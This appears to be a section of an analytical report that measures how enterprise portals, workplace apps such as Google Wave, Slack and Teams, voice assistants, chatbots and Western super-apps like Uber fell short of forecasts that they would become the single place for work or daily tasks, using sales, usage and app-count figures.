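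The vendors tried to fix this with shared standards. One, completed in October 2003, let a developer write a panel once and run it on any portal that followed the standard. Another, described in OASIS's *Web Services for Remote Portlets TC*, let a portal display panels running on someone else's computers without special code for each. Yang and Allan's *A Deep Look at Web Services for Remote Portlets (WSRP) and WSRP4J* found that several open-source portals' versions of the second standard were still immature. Even a perfect standard would have left companies to connect their own data, which one supplier of portal tools said customers "always, always" had to do with custom programming.

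WeChat largely avoids this problem because taxi firms and restaurants build their own mini-programs to reach its hundreds of millions of users. Nobody had a comparable reason to build panels for a portal that only one company's staff would see, so the company usually paid for them. Parkes (2002), in *Portals*, reported that 61% of firms could not identify any way to measure the return on a portal. Parkes also found companies "overrun" with separate portals that individual departments had built, although a portal was meant to be a single gateway.

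### The size of the miss

The measured market was far smaller than Merrill Lynch's forecast. Gartner (2002), a research firm, counted sales of new portal licences in 2001, and Parkes gives IDC's figure for the same year. *Enterprise Portal Software Gets Competitive* gives Gartner's figure for 2007.

| Year | Portal sales | Who and what |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $4.4 billion | Merrill Lynch, estimate of the existing market |
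| 2001 | $709 million | Gartner, measured |
| 2001 | $461 million | IDC, measured |
| 2002 | $14.8 billion | Merrill Lynch, forecast |
| 2006 | $2.6 billion | IDC, forecast |
| 2007 | $1.1 billion | Gartner, measured |

Merrill Lynch expected growth of about 36% a year, which implies sales of about $10.9 billion in 2001. Gartner counted about a fifteenth of that, and IDC about a twenty-fourth. In 2007, the market was still about a thirteenth of the $14.8 billion that Merrill Lynch had forecast for 2002.

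Taken at face value, this comparison is unfair to Merrill Lynch, whose $4.4 billion covered a much wider market: business intelligence (software for analysing company data), content management, data warehouses and data management. IDM's *The genesis of the EIP* complained that the analysts had "cobbled together" their total from these established industries. Gartner and IDC counted only products sold as portals, and Gartner's 2001 figure covered only new licences. Even for the same label in the same year, their figures were more than 50% apart.

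Shilakes and Tylman expected these separate kinds of software to consolidate into portals. If they had, portal sales should at least have matched what those industries were already earning. But portal sales in 2007 were a quarter of the $4.4 billion that Merrill Lynch had counted for the industries in 1998. Unless the industries had shrunk by three-quarters, most of their sales never moved into portals.

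IDC used a narrower definition and started from measured sales, but its forecast was still far too high. It predicted $2.6 billion for 2006, more than twice what Gartner measured a year later. Because IDC's counts ran lower than Gartner's, its forecast was probably even further off by its own definition.

META Group, another research firm, forecast adoption instead of sales. It expected 85% of the world's 2,000 largest companies to have selected a portal framework by 2004, up from about 20% at the time, according to *Enterprises Sailing Towards Portals*. Sales figures can't show whether that happened, because a company could select a framework that came with software it already had. Selecting a framework also didn't mean a company would rely on it. Even in its optimistic forecast, META Group expected only 15% of organisations to treat portals as core systems by 2004, and 35% by 2007.

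### How the suites absorbed the portal

At the height of the craze in 2000, more than 100 companies sold portal software. Most were small and unprofitable, and the economic slowdown soon began to put them out of business. Large software companies drove out the rest by building basic portal features into products that customers already used and charging extra for more advanced versions. SAP, which makes software for accounts, stock and personnel, bought the portal company TopTier in 2001. The database company Oracle included a portal in its server software. Microsoft released SharePoint Portal Server in 2001 for finding and sharing documents within Office and Windows.

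A company's existing suppliers had an advantage in selling it a portal. Much of the cost lay in connecting systems, and a supplier could connect its own more easily than an outsider could. Its sales force was also already visiting the customer. IBM sold its portal partly to companies that used its other products, such as Lotus Notes. Small vendors generally had the better record of installations at first, but the large ones sold hard to their existing customers and caught up. By then the leading products were so alike that these advantages mattered more.

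Gartner (2003) described the suites that were replacing the stand-alone portal. One type combined a portal with the server software on which a company ran its applications and the tools for linking them. Another combined it with search, document management and shared workspaces. Gartner forecast that most businesses would stop buying portals separately by 2004, and that the market for them would "essentially disappear" by 2005. The market still had sales of $1.1 billion in 2007, but its suppliers had changed almost completely. In 2001 the five largest suppliers together had 32% of the market. In 2007 IBM had 33.4%, Oracle had 32.4% including BEA, a rival it had just bought, and Microsoft had 19.7%, so three companies had more than 85%.

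META Group had ranked Microsoft among the weakest portal suppliers, fit only for small-scale use. Microsoft rose without having to win over the technical departments that bought from IBM and Oracle. Gartner's Joanne Correia explained that it sold through individual business departments, and SharePoint worked with the Office documents those departments already had. Microsoft later used its strong position in office software again when workplace chat arrived.

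Company portals also fail the test, though this is less certain than for consumer portals. Sales figures don't show how much of their work employees did through a portal, and they may omit portals that came free with a larger suite. Many large companies did end up with some kind of internal home page, but it usually linked to e-mail, documents and business applications that people kept using separately. That is far from Murray's idea that the portal would be the desktop.

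## Single workspaces: Google Wave, Slack, Teams and Workplace

Company portals mostly displayed work that people still did in other programs. The single workspaces that came next were meant to hold a company's messages, documents and tasks in one place, so that people could do the work there too. Google Wave was first, in 2009, followed by Slack in 2014, Facebook's Workplace in 2016 and Microsoft Teams in 2017. Only Teams became the usual choice for a very large number of companies.

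### Google Wave

Google Wave was the idea of Lars and Jens Rasmussen, brothers whose mapping start-up had grown into Google Maps. Jens pointed out that e-mail imitated the posted letter and instant messaging imitated the phone call, although people had since invented blogs, wikis and shared documents. In his launch post, which Google (2009) published on 28 May, Lars asked why people had to live with a divide between e-mail and chat, or between conversations and documents, and whether one system could cover most of the ways people communicated on the web. He told Technologizer that the project began with the question of what e-mail might look like if it were invented today.

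In Google Wave, a user created a "wave" and added people to it. Everyone on the wave could reply at the bottom, insert a reply in the middle, or edit the original text, and they saw each other's typing almost instantly, letter by letter. A wave worked as a chat when people were online together, as e-mail when they replied the next day, and as a shared document when they rewrote each other's sentences. Someone who joined late could use "playback" to replay how the wave had developed. Outside developers could add small programs, such as a travel planner or a robot that checked computer code.

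The hard part was keeping everyone's copy the same while several people typed. Suppose a wave contains the words "Meet Monday". One person adds "Please " at the start, which is seven characters, while another deletes the eleventh character, the final "y". On the first person's screen, the eleventh character is now the "t" in "Meet", so the software has to move the deletion seven places along before applying it. Wave made these adjustments continuously, whereas Lotus Notes had asked users to pick a version when two of them changed the same document.

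Google also wanted other organisations to run Wave on their own servers. It published the rules servers used to exchange waves, so that people at different companies could share a wave, as they could already exchange e-mail. That made Wave much more open than WeChat.

Developers at Wave's first demonstration stood and cheered, and some waved their laptops. The Independent reported that Google then kept Wave invitation-only for about eight months and opened it to the public in May 2010. On 4 August, less than three months later, Google announced that it would stop developing Wave as a separate product. Hölzle (2010) explained in *Update on Google Wave* that it had too few users. In a separate notice to its business customers, Google (2010) described Wave as compelling for particular tasks, such as small groups discussing and drafting something together, but said it had not grown quickly enough.

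Neither notice explains why people stayed away. Weintraub (2010), in *Google Wave's goodbye*, called Wave the "spork" of communications services, half spoon and half fork. The invitation system probably did more damage. Early users could not use Wave with colleagues who had no account, so they had to keep checking e-mail as well, and Wave became one more inbox. Grudin described the same difficulty with shared calendars, but Google made it worse by limiting how many colleagues could join.

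Three months is a short time to judge such a product after opening it to everyone. Notes took about four years to sell 500,000 copies. Wave still fails the ten-year test, but its failure is weak evidence that people did not want mail, chat and documents together. Google said it would reuse the technology, and live typing is now an ordinary feature of Google Docs. Google sells Docs, Gmail and its chat program together as Google Workspace, but people still use them as separate programs.

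### Slack and Workplace

Slack began as the internal chat system of a small company that was making an online game. The game failed, and in 2014 the company released the chat system instead. Its basic unit is the channel, a running conversation about one project or subject that colleagues can join and search. A new member of a project can read everything posted in its channel since the project began, whereas with e-mail they would see only the messages sent after they were added to the list. Other companies' programs can also post in a channel, so a team sees a customer complaint or a software fault next to its own discussion.

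When Slack applied to list its shares in 2019, it told investors that the product was often best explained as a replacement for e-mail inside an organisation. It also described Slack as a single place where people could work together and reach their other software. This second promise was much larger, but Slack did not offer to replace that other software. It expected people to keep buying it and connect it to Slack.

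Slack grew quickly at first. It was the fastest-growing app of 2015 among customers of Okta, whose software lets employees sign in once to all their work apps, according to Okta's *Businesses at Work 2025* (2025). Slack had more than 10 million daily users by January 2019 and reported 12 million that October. It also reported that people at paying companies kept Slack connected for more than nine hours each working day and actively used it for about 90 minutes, a little under a fifth of an eight-hour day. This is one of the few direct measures of how much work happened in a single workspace, but it covers only paying companies, and Slack had good reason to choose a flattering figure.

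In December 2020, Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customers, agreed to buy Slack for $27.7 billion. It planned to make Slack the interface for its other products. Slack had presented itself as neutral among the many suppliers whose software it connected, and the deal made one of those suppliers its owner. Customers could still connect other companies' programs to Slack.

Facebook's entry was closer to a company social network. Facebook began testing it in early 2015 as Facebook at Work. Lars Rasmussen, who had moved there from Google, led the engineering. It went on sale in October 2016 as Workplace, with a news feed, groups, chat and live video, and companies paid one to three dollars a month per active user. Facebook offered it as an alternative to all-staff e-mails and the company intranet, and hoped it would suit employees such as shop workers who had no desk or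 company e-mail address. Its main advantage was its familiar design, since most of these employees already knew how to use Facebook.

Workplace had seven million paying users by May 2021. Three years later Meta, formerly Facebook, announced that it would close the service to concentrate on AI and the "metaverse", its name for shared virtual worlds. Customers could use Workplace normally until the end of August 2025, then read and download their data until the end of May 2026. Seven million paying users would have been a good result for a start-up, but at a few dollars a month each they were a very small business for Meta, which earned nearly all its money from advertising. Unlike Microsoft, Meta also had no office software to sell alongside Workplace.

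### How Office spread Teams

Microsoft announced Teams in November 2016 and released it the following March as the "hub for teamwork" in Office. It combined Slack-like chat channels with calls, video meetings and file sharing, and could open other companies' apps. Microsoft included it by default in Office 365 and Microsoft 365, the subscriptions through which businesses got Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook.

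A company that wanted Slack had to approve a new supplier, check its security and find the money. Slack's cheapest paid plan cost $6.67 per person per month in 2019, or about $80,000 a year for 1,000 employees. A company with Office already had Teams. Employees could sign in with their Outlook accounts, and their meetings appeared in the Outlook calendar. Teams kept shared files in SharePoint, Microsoft's existing document software. A manager who preferred Slack might still have found it hard to justify paying for both.

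The two companies reported these user numbers:

| Date | Product | Users |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Slack | More than 10 million a day |
| July 2019 | Teams | 13 million a day |
| October 2019 | Slack | 12 million a day |
| November 2019 | Teams | 20 million a day |
| April 2020 | Teams | 75 million a day |
| April 2021 | Teams | 145 million a day |
| October 2023 | Teams | 320 million a month |

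Teams passed Slack in a little over two years, before the pandemic sent office workers home. Its lead then became enormous, but the user figures overstate its success in chat. Microsoft counted anyone who did something deliberate in Teams during the day, including joining a meeting. Millions of people needed video meetings in the spring of 2020, and many of them would have counted as Teams users without sending a message. Some of the growth also came from customers Microsoft was moving from Skype for Business, its older program for calls and chat, whose online version it shut down in July 2021.

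Giving a product away with Office does not guarantee that people will use it. In 2012 Microsoft paid $1.2 billion for Yammer, a social network for companies, and later added it to Office subscriptions, but it never became a standard tool the way Teams did. Bundling removed the cost of trying Teams, and chat and meetings gave people a reason to open it every day. Microsoft's e-mail product, Exchange, had spread in a similar way in the 1990s.

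### Slack's complaint and the European settlement

In 2020, Slack complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft avoids EU fine by agreeing to unbundle Teams from Microsoft 365* (2025) summarises Slack's argument that bundling Teams with Microsoft 365 gave Teams an unfair advantage. The German video-meeting company alfaview filed a second complaint. The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023. Its *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* sets out the preliminary findings it sent Microsoft in June 2024.

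The Commission considered Microsoft dominant in office software that businesses use over the internet. EU law lets a dominant company sell several products but limits how far it can use its strength in one market to win another. The Commission found that Microsoft had tied Teams to its office programs since at least April 2019, which gave Teams a head start in distribution that rivals could not match. Limits on how well competing chat tools worked with Outlook and Word increased that advantage. The Commission also worried that giving every Office customer a chat tool would make it harder for companies that sold only one kind of software to compete with Microsoft's whole suite.

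Microsoft had begun to offer some suites without Teams in 2023 and 2024, but the Commission considered this insufficient. On 12 September 2025 it accepted a longer list of promises:

- Microsoft must offer the suites without Teams at a lower price, and let customers with long-term licences switch to them.
- It may not give bigger discounts on suites with Teams than on suites without it.
- It must let competing chat tools work properly with certain Microsoft products, and let their makers build the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint into their own software.
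- European customers must be able to take their Teams messages with them to another product.

After rivals and customers commented on a first version of its promises, Microsoft also widened the price gap between some suites with and without Teams by 50%. It chose to apply the new suites and prices worldwide. Most of the promises last seven years, but those on compatibility and moving data last ten. An independent trustee monitors whether Microsoft keeps them. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover without first proving that it broke competition law.

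Slack and alfaview withdrew their complaints. The settlement does not establish that Microsoft acted illegally, so it does not show how much of Teams' growth came from the bundle. It does suggest that the bundle mattered, because the Commission thought only a lower price and better access for rivals would restore competition.

The timing limits what the settlement can change. The decision came more than six years after April 2019, and in that time Teams grew from roughly Slack's size to hundreds of millions of users. Ending the bundle does not remove the network effect it helped create. A company that leaves Teams now saves some money, but it must retrain its staff and persuade its partners to meet somewhere else.

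### Whether companies used fewer programs

If Teams or Slack had become the one place for work, companies should have needed fewer other apps. Okta is well placed to count them because its customers connect their apps to its sign-in service. Its yearly reports give the average number of apps per customer and how many customers with Microsoft 365 also have Google Workspace, the rival office suite. The earlier figures come from Digitalisation World's *200+ apps power the business* and *Collaboration apps, security and best-of-breed technologies are on the rise*, and the later ones from Okta's *Businesses at Work 2024* and its 2025 successor.

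| Okta's report for | Average apps per customer | Microsoft 365 customers that also use Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 88 | 33% |
| 2022 | 89 | 38% |
| 2023 | 89 | 42% |
| 2024 | 93 | 45% |
| 2025 (covering 2024) | 101 | 48% |

The average hardly moved while Teams was growing fastest, then rose. It never fell during this period. Nobody can say what the average would have been without Teams, so Teams may have kept it down for a few years by replacing separate chat and video apps. But any apps it replaced were too few to offset the other programs companies were adding.

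Companies even bought products that did the same job as ones they already had. In the 2020 report, 78% of Okta's Office customers also had at least one app that overlapped with something in Office. The share with Slack rose from 32% in the 2021 report to 38% in the 2024 report, although these companies could use Teams at no extra charge. Zoom's share rose from 42% to 45% between the 2021 and 2022 reports. This is multi-homing by companies, and individual employees may not use both products. An engineering department may keep Slack while everyone else uses Teams, or a company may acquire another one that runs on Google's programs.

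Okta's figures are strongly biased because companies buy its service when they have many apps from different suppliers. A company that used only Microsoft's products could rely on Microsoft's own sign-in system. Okta also benefits when companies spread their purchases. "If one company made all the technology we would be in trouble," its chief executive, Todd McKinnon, told Fortune (2019). The average for ordinary companies is therefore probably much lower than 101, and the overlap with Google is probably lower too. However, Netskope's *10 Insights from 10 Years of Okta Businesses at Work* (2025) points out that Okta counts only the apps a company's technical staff have connected, while employees adopt many others without asking.

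The trend in the average number of apps per company is more useful than the level, though new customers joining Okta could shift the average without any company changing its habits. The trend is more credible because the rise appears in very different places. In the 2025 report, the average grew 9% in the United States, to 114, and 31% in Japan, to 46. Large companies went from 187 apps in 2021 to 231 in the 2024 report.

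A company can add apps without its employees splitting their work among more places. Many of the new apps are security products, such as firewalls and tools for proving compliance with data-protection rules, which most employees rarely open. Security and collaboration apps together make up 60% of Okta's most popular apps. A firm could add ten security tools while its staff spent more of the day in Teams. The overlap figures are better evidence than the app count on whether one program took over, because Slack, Zoom and Google Workspace are all places where people write, meet and share documents.

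*Businesses at Work 2026* (Smith, 2026) summarised Okta's data up to October 2025, but concentrated on security for AI agents and gave no worldwide average. Okta's Japanese office published a national average in an invitation to an online briefing, *日本企業は「平均53アプリ」時代へ。アプリ乱立とAIリスクにどう立ち向かうか?* (2026). Companies in Japan used 53 apps on average, up from 46 a year before. Japan started from a low number, so it may have been catching up with other countries, but its companies were clearly still adding apps. They were also adding AI suppliers, as the share of companies with only one AI provider fell slightly in June 2026 (Okta, 2026).

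### The scores

Wave and Workplace clearly fail the ten-year test. Slack may have led the market for workplace chat before 2019, but Teams overtook it when Slack was about five years old. Slack remains a large business, and Okta ranked it the seventh most popular app of 2024, ahead of most of the software it connects to.

Teams is a provisional success in workplace chat and meetings. Microsoft had more than 400 million paid business seats for Office in early 2024. Teams had 320 million monthly users, which suggests that most people who had Office at work used it. The ratio is not quite a market share, because some Teams users had free accounts and some companies used other products. Teams turns ten in March 2027, and there is no sign in these figures that a rival is about to overtake it.

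Bundling therefore gave a very large number of companies the same chat and meeting tool, which Lotus and the portal companies never managed for long. It did not give them one program for all their work. People can open Office files inside Teams, but Microsoft has kept Outlook for e-mail, Excel for spreadsheets and Word for documents. Companies that pay for all of these still buy Salesforce to track their customers, and nearly half of those in Okta's data also use Google's office programs.

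## Voice assistants and chatbots that were to replace apps

While Slack and Teams were competing for the office, voice assistants and chatbots were supposed to make phone apps unnecessary. People would say or type what they wanted, and an assistant would find the right service and use it to complete the task. Apple had launched Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, in 2011, and Amazon had followed in 2014 with Alexa, which people mostly used through a speaker at home. The forecasts about these assistants are the closest precedent for what AI companies now predict about agents, and Gartner's forecasts included numbers and dates.

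### Forecasts of a "postapp era"

Gartner (2015) predicted that smart agents would "facilitate 40 percent of mobile interactions" by 2020, and that a "postapp era" would begin to dominate. These agents, including virtual personal assistants, would learn from what people did on their phones, predict what they needed and eventually act for them. Gartner (2016) predicted that 20% of all smartphone interactions would go through virtual personal assistants by 2019, and that many apps would become "subservants" of those assistants.

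Gartner's own surveys showed that phone assistants were far from replacing apps. In late 2016, 42% of Americans and 32% of Britons in its sample had used one in the previous three months, and most users of Siri and its Google equivalent asked about the weather. Gartner (2017) still announced the "beginning of the post-app era", because the share of people who used six to ten apps a month had fallen by about six points to 33%. That figure alone doesn't show a decline in app use, since some of those people may have started using eleven or more. In the same announcement, a Gartner analyst said that the conversational interface "is not replacing apps".

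The press mostly dropped such qualifications. TechRadar's *Goodbye apps, hello smart agents* presented the 40% as something that would happen, though it quoted Nils Lenke of the speech-software company Nuance, who expected apps to last as long as smartphones did.

### What people did with their phones in 2019 and 2020

Gartner's announcements did not define an "interaction", and no available measure matches the forecasts exactly. The nearest substitute combines three figures from Apple. Siri handled 25 billion requests a month in June 2020, according to The Next Web's *Apple introduces Translate and a smarter Siri* (2020). Apple (2020) had counted more than 1.5 billion active devices that January, so Siri handled about half a request per device per day. Apple had earlier told reporters that the average iPhone user unlocked the phone 80 times a day, according to MacRumors' *Average iPhone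 Unlocked 80 Times Per Day* (2016).

If each unlock counts as one interaction, Gartner's forecasts required far more requests than Siri received. Voicebot's *Over Half of Smartphone Owners Use Voice Assistants, Siri Leads the Pack* (2018) provides figures for a second comparison, with assistants of every brand.

| | Assistant requests per day |
|---|---|
| Needed for Gartner's 40%, at 80 interactions a day | 32 |
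| Needed for Gartner's 20%, at 80 interactions a day | 16 |
| Siri in 2020, per Apple device | About 0.5 |
| Phone assistants in 2017 | About 0.3 |
| Smart speakers, per owner | 2.8 |

The Siri figure is rough because Apple's device count includes Macs and watches. Even if only half the devices were iPhones and every request came from them, each iPhone would have averaged about one request a day, or 1.4% of 80 unlocks. An unlock often leads to several actions, so Siri's share of actions was probably lower still. Apple reported 2.5 billion Siri requests a day in September 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple* (2026). That is three times the 2020 rate, but still fewer than two a day for each device Apple counted in 2020.

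Americans spent 2 hours 57 minutes a day in mobile apps in 2019 and 26 minutes in mobile browsers, according to eMarketer's *Average US Time Spent with Mobile in 2019 Has Increased* (2019). In 2020, apps had 88% of mobile internet time, a share that eMarketer's *The Majority of Americans' Mobile Time Spent Takes Place in Apps* described as still rising. Time spent understates the use of assistants, because a spoken request takes only seconds. But if apps were being replaced, downloads should have fallen, and they rose 7% worldwide in 2020, to 218 billion, according to Odendaal's *Report points to significant increase in time spent using apps in 2020* (2021). Lockdowns explain some of that growth.

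Many people used assistants occasionally, but far fewer used them regularly. An October 2020 survey of American adults for Voicebot's *Voice Assistant Use on Smartphones Rise* (2020) put phone assistant use at 56.4%. *Vocal Interactivity in Crowds, Flocks and Swarms* (2019) cites a study in which a third of smartphone owners used their assistant daily and half hardly used it at all.

The 40% in Gartner's 2015 forecast might have been right if "other agents" included the software that chooses posts for a social media feed. But people read those feeds in apps, so the "postapp era" would still have been wrong. The 2016 forecast was specifically about virtual personal assistants, and it was probably too high by a factor of ten or more. Assistants came nowhere near handling half of what people do on a phone, so they fail the ten-year test.

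### How Alexa booked a table

Alexa could do some things itself, such as setting a timer. For most outside services it needed a "skill", a small voice program that another company wrote. According to Amazon's *Understand Custom Skills*, that company had to choose a name that users would say to reach the skill, define a set of "intents" (the actions the skill could carry out), write sample phrases for each intent, and build and run the online service that did the work.

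The reservation company OpenTable offered an Alexa skill for booking restaurants. Such a skill might have an intent called "book a table", with blanks, which Amazon calls slots, for the restaurant, date, time and party size. When someone asked for a table for four on Friday, Alexa would turn the speech into text, match it to the intent, and put "four" and "Friday" in their slots. It would then send this information to OpenTable's computers, which would look for a free table and return a sentence for Alexa to speak.

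This could fail at several points:

- **Wording.** If someone asked for somewhere quiet near the theatre, Alexa might hear every word correctly, but a skill with no slot for "quiet" could do nothing with it. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* sets a limit of 250 intents per skill, and the developer had to think of each one in advance.
- **Discovery.** The user had to know that the skill existed. For its British version, OpenTable suggested saying "Alexa, launch OpenTable", although Alexa could also recommend the skill to someone who asked for a reservation.
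- **Partners.** OpenTable covered about 42,000 restaurants. If the restaurant was not one of them, no phrasing would get a table through the skill.

Many users had trouble discovering what voice assistants could do. In NPR's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2020* (2020), a survey of American adults, 38% of smart speaker owners said they found new skills by trial and error, the most common answer, and 61% said they did not know enough about their speaker to use all its features. In a survey for Adobe's *Voice Trends & Statistics* (2019), 94% of voice users called the technology easy to use, but 49% sometimes didn't know where to begin a task. A speaker without a screen can't display its functions as an app does.

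### Messenger bots

Facebook tried a similar system with text. In April 2016 it let businesses build bots, automated accounts that people could message in its chat app, Messenger. *Messenger Platform at F8* (Marcus, 2016) reported that more than 900 million people used Messenger each month and described bots for uses such as weather updates and customer service. The audience was about as large as WeChat's, so a lack of users can't explain what followed.

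As with Alexa, businesses wrote the services themselves. Rosenberg (2016), in *How To Build Bots for Messenger*, told developers that their bots could send text, images and buttons, and that Facebook thought people would rather tap buttons than learn how to talk to a bot. Developers who wanted free-form conversation could use a Facebook tool that turned a typed sentence into structured data, much as Alexa filled its slots.

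Chatbots struggled most with typed sentences. Facebook's bots could handle only 30% of requests without human help, according to Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot*. Everlane, a clothing shop and one of the first partners, gave up its bot and went back to e-mail. In March 2017 Facebook added a permanent menu and let developers switch off typing, according to The Register's *Confirmed* (2017). Syd Lawrence, whose company built bots, welcomed the change and said customers preferred pressing buttons. A bot made of menus and buttons is very close to a small app, so Facebook had largely returned to the kind of product that bots were meant to replace.

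### Facebook M and its human staff

Facebook also built its own assistant, M, which it began testing in Messenger in 2015 with a small group of people. M could book restaurants and flights, order flowers and deal with customer service for the user. It could do all this because a human contractor took over, without telling the user, when the software did not understand a request, according to Big Medium's *Facebook's Perfect, Impossible Chatbot*. Facebook recorded every step the contractors took so it could train the software to copy them, according to Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs*.

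The software did not learn fast enough. In April 2017 Facebook released a much weaker public version of M that only offered suggestions during chats. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) described this version suggesting dinner plans to two friends who were discussing a novel with bloodless corpses. Facebook closed the original M in January 2018. According to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018), it never had any chance of growing beyond the test because it depended on people.

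M is still the most informative of these cases. Its contractors understood ordinary language and could deal with businesses that had never written a bot, so M avoided the wording problem and much of the partner problem. It failed because it cost too much. No public figures exist on how often the testers used it, so M is not evidence that people would have given up their apps for a good assistant.

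### Amazon's losses

Amazon sold its Echo speakers cheaply and hoped to earn the money back when people shopped through Alexa. It sold many, but people used them mainly for music, weather and timers. Futurism repeated a former senior employee's fear that "we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer". Fortune (2022), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the division that made the speakers had lost more than $5 billion a year. The Journal later put the division's losses from 2017 to 2021 at over $25 billion. These losses also cover Kindles, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells, so Alexa's share is unknown.

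Amazon already had its customers' cards and addresses, so missing payment details can't explain the weak sales. People probably disliked buying things they couldn't see or compare. Other companies' services may have had more trouble with payment. Rosenberg's list of a Messenger bot's main functions at launch did not include taking money, whereas WeChat users had been setting up payment since the red packets of 2014. But none of these sources measures how many purchases Facebook's bots lost for that reason, so payment is the least certain explanation.

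### Which of the failures AI has since fixed

AI has largely solved the language problem. In *VisionClaw* (2026), people wearing smart glasses gave spoken commands to an AI agent that chose its own steps. The agent took an average of 3.2 actions per command and gave no response to only 2% of commands. The test covered 555 commands, which must have come from about four people, and a response is not always correct. Still, the contrast with bots that needed human help for 70% of requests is very large.

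Better language understanding also makes assistants less dependent on partners. An agent can use a restaurant's website, as M's contractors could, without waiting for the restaurant to write a skill. Nearly a third of the actions in *VisionClaw* involved operating a web browser. Users also don't have to remember the name of a skill, though they still need some idea of what the agent can do.

Newer assistants still need partners. When OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites, OpenTable's *Filling seats with smarter tech* announced that OpenTable was a launch partner and that Operator would search its listings. Amazon's Alexa+ accepts requests in ordinary conversation, but an outside reservation service still makes the booking, according to Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*. Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt Siri that can find a hotel confirmation in old e-mails,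 but Siri can search other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Apple's search system.

Assistants also had to compete with the touchscreen. Smart speaker owners used their assistants about eight times as often as phone users did. Voicebot argued in 2018 that this was because a speaker does almost nothing without its assistant, while phone users can do the same things by touch. Asking for a taxi saves little effort when the taxi app is one tap away and already has the address. Agents that only replace such taps will have the same problem, however well they understand speech. Agents have a better chance with long or tedious tasks, which the assistants of 2016 could not do.

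## Western consumer super-apps: Uber, PayPal and X

Gartner had predicted that assistants would make apps less important. Seven years later it forecast that people would do more inside a few very large apps, with more than half the world's population using several super-apps every day by 2027 (Perri, 2022).

Gartner counted an app as a super-app only if it had its own features and gave people access to mini-programs that others had created independently, so an app in which one company offered many services did not qualify. Perri expected growth mainly because young people who grew up with smartphones want powerful, simple mobile services. The article has no estimate of how many people already used super-apps, so readers could not tell how much growth the forecast required.

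### The forecast with a year left

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so the forecast requires more than 4.1 billion of them to use at least two super-apps a day. WeChat, the largest, had 1.45 billion monthly users in September 2026. LINE has roughly 200 million in its main Asian markets, Zalo about 80 million and KakaoTalk about 50 million. Even if all these users were different people and each used two super-apps every day, the total would be only about 1.8 billion, a little over a fifth of the world's population. Indian payment apps such as Paytm also host mini-programs, but the shortfall of 2.3 billion people is far larger than India's entire population.

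Many people in China use both WeChat and Alipay, and WeChat's daily mini-program users in 2023 equalled about 43% of the population. In the West, the share of people who use super-apps is close to zero because hardly any exist. Forrester's *The Super App Window Has Closed*, published after Elon Musk renamed Twitter "X" in 2023, found no super-apps in the West and advised companies to stop trying to build one.

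Gartner's forecast will almost certainly miss by a wide margin. It would come closer under a looser definition that counted Meta's apps, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta reported in 2025 that about 3.5 billion people a day used at least one of them. But Gartner's definition required independent mini-programs, and without that requirement "super-app" would mean little more than a popular app.

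### Uber's "operating system for your everyday life"

On 26 September 2019, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wrote in *An Operating System for Everyday Life* that Uber should be people's "go-to app" however they wanted to move around their city and whatever they needed. Uber had 100 million active consumers at the time, and its food delivery business was still much newer than its ride business.

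Uber began testing an app that showed rides and food delivery side by side. It added public transport times and fares in a few cities, put electric bikes and scooters on the map, and sold a pass in ten cities that covered rides and food. It also said it would open its platform to outside entrepreneurs, but only through a six-month programme in which a few people would develop businesses with its staff. This was far narrower than WeChat's mini-programs.

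Uber soon gave up some of these services. In 2020 it handed its bike and scooter business to Lime, a scooter company, and sold its air-taxi division to Joby Aviation. Food delivery grew substantially, and in the third quarter of 2026 its bookings were within $1 billion of ride bookings (Szumski, *Uber Earnings*, 2026). That quarter, Uber had 215 million monthly consumers and gross bookings, the total value of what customers ordered, of $59.8 billion (secwatch.observer, *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B*, 2026).

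Khosrowshahi renewed the promise in April 2026, announcing "one app for everything" in *GO–GET 2026*. Americans could book hotels supplied by the travel company Expedia, with a selection that would eventually exceed 700,000 properties. OpenTable supplied restaurant reservations. Customers could ask a courier to buy things from shops that were not on Uber, and one search bar covered places, meals and products. Uber's product chief told Axios that the company wanted to keep users inside its own services, especially when they travelled (*Uber expands into hotels in "everything app" push*, 2026).

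Uber chose these partners and built their services into its own app, so it has become an app with many services but not a super-app by Gartner's definition.

### How many customers use both rides and delivery

Seven years is long enough to see whether Uber's customers used even its two main services together. The figures below are from Uber executives' remarks to investors in the company's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026).

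| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers who use both rides and delivery | 20% | August 2026 |
| Riders who had never tried Uber Eats | 30% | November 2025 |
| Riders who had never tried Uber's grocery and retail delivery | 75% | November 2025 |
| Delivery bookings made in the rides app | About 12% | August 2025 |
| Delivery bookings made by members of Uber One, a paid membership | More than 70% | August 2026 |

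Four in five customers use Uber for only one of its main services, rides or Eats. Part of the reason is that Uber does not offer both everywhere, but when Uber counted only the markets with both in November 2025, the share of customers using both was still about 20%. Seventy percent of riders had tried Eats at least once, so many tried it without making it a habit.

Khosrowshahi said that the 20% generate three times the bookings of people who use one service and that Uber keeps 35% more of them. If a fifth of customers spend three times as much as the rest, they account for about 43% of all bookings. But people who travel and eat out a lot are likely to use both services and to spend more anyway, so persuading a rider to order dinner would not necessarily triple what that rider spends.

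The share is also rising slowly. Khosrowshahi said in August 2026 that the number of people using both services was growing one and a half times as fast as the number using one. Uber's total audience grew 16% over the year, which implies that the number of customers who use both grew about 22% and the rest 14.5%. At those rates, the share would rise from 20% to 21% in a year and take more than twenty years to reach half. Uber's planned purchase of Delivery Hero, a food-delivery company based in Berlin, would nearly double the number of markets with both services, but the deal won't close before the second half of 2027.

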